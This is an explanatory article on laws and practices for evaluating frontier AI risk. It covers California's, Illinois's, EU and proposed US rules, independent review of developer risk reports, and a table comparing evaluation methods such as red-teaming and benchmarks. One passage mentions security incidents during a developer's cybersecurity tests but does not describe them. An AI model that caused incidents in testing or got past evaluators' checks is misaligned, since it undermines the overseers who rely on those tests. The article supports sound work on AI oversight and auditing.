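California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments and results, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. The law does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. Companies may black out trade secrets and anything that could endanger public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the public can't request these summaries.

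The California law covers expert-level help with biological weapons, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out persuasion campaigns, so a developer could comply without testing whether its model can manipulate people.

Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

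The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must normally use independent evaluators as well as their own staff and send a detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint experts to test it.

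Congress could give the US government a similar role. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. A company that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Some of the testing would be classified, so officials would see results that the public could not. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

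These laws mostly require companies to assess the risk and explain their conclusions. They do not settle who has the burden of proof when an assessment is inconclusive.

### Who controls the evidence?

Developers usually choose the tests and decide what to publish, even though they profit from finding that a model is safe enough to release. They also have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of a biological test could help an attacker.

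Outside review can reduce the problem without making everything public. Anthropic gave METR the part of its February risk report on automated AI research for an independent assessment (METR, 2026). METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It could then tell readers whether the withheld material changed its conclusions.

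Anthropic's policy does not guarantee a full outside review of biological risk. It requires one only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information, so a model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering a review. The Next Web notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review since April 2026 but had not done so for the August report.

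Elected officials can also have trouble getting answers. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents during cybersecurity tests, the office of US Representative Casar sent the company a letter listing questions it had not fully answered. These included which models and time period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

Anthropic suggests in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Until governments arrange this, it suggests, independent auditors could do the job under voluntary agreements. It also sensibly says that reviewers should have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on AI developers to survive. But a company that chooses its own reviewers can still avoid the harshest ones,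 so a regulator should choose or at least approve them.

Independent testers also need access to more than the finished product. Anthropic's filters were missing from its contractors' platforms, so someone who tested only the public version of Claude would not have found the gap. An auditor would have needed to see a list of every way of accessing the model and check the safeguards on each.

An auditor of capability tests should see the plan that researchers wrote beforehand and know exactly which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how large an effect the test could have missed. Most of this can be published without helping an attacker, and the rest can go to reviewers with security clearance.

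### Matching the method to the decision

Quick methods help policymakers decide what to do about next week's release, while slow ones are better for checking the assumptions behind a whole policy. The costs below are rough, except those from METR's figures for biology benchmarks and the Active Site trial.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Question it answers | Commonest misreading | Decision it can support |
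|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Days to weeks | Specialists' time | Can the model do this at all? | "The testers found nothing, so it can't." | Fixing a weakness or ordering more tests |
| Benchmark | Hours, once built | $0.4 million to $2.9 million to build | How does the model compare with experts and earlier models? | "It beats virologists, so amateurs can make a virus." | Screening every release |
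| Written uplift study | Weeks to months | Pay for participants and expert graders | Does AI improve answers or plans more than the internet does? | "The plans are better, so they would work." | Adding safeguards as a precaution |
| Laboratory trial | More than a year | About $1.9 million | Does AI help people do the practical work? | "There was no significant difference, so AI doesn't help." | Revising thresholds and the assumptions behind them |
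| Persuasion experiment | Days to months | Low for each participant | How far does a message move people who receive it? | "Opinions moved ten points, so an election would too." | Choosing which kinds of campaign to monitor |
| Records of misuse | Continuous, but often months late | Investigators and access to user data | Who is misusing AI, and how? | "We know of nine cases, so there were nine." | Closing accounts and repairing safeguards |
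| Expert forecast | Weeks to months | Experts' time | What do informed people expect? | "Experts found that the risk is 0.3 per cent." | Agreeing in advance which results will trigger action |
| Risk model | Months | Analysts' and reviewers' time | Which assumptions matter most? | "The model measured the chance of an attack." | Comparing safeguards and choosing what to study next |
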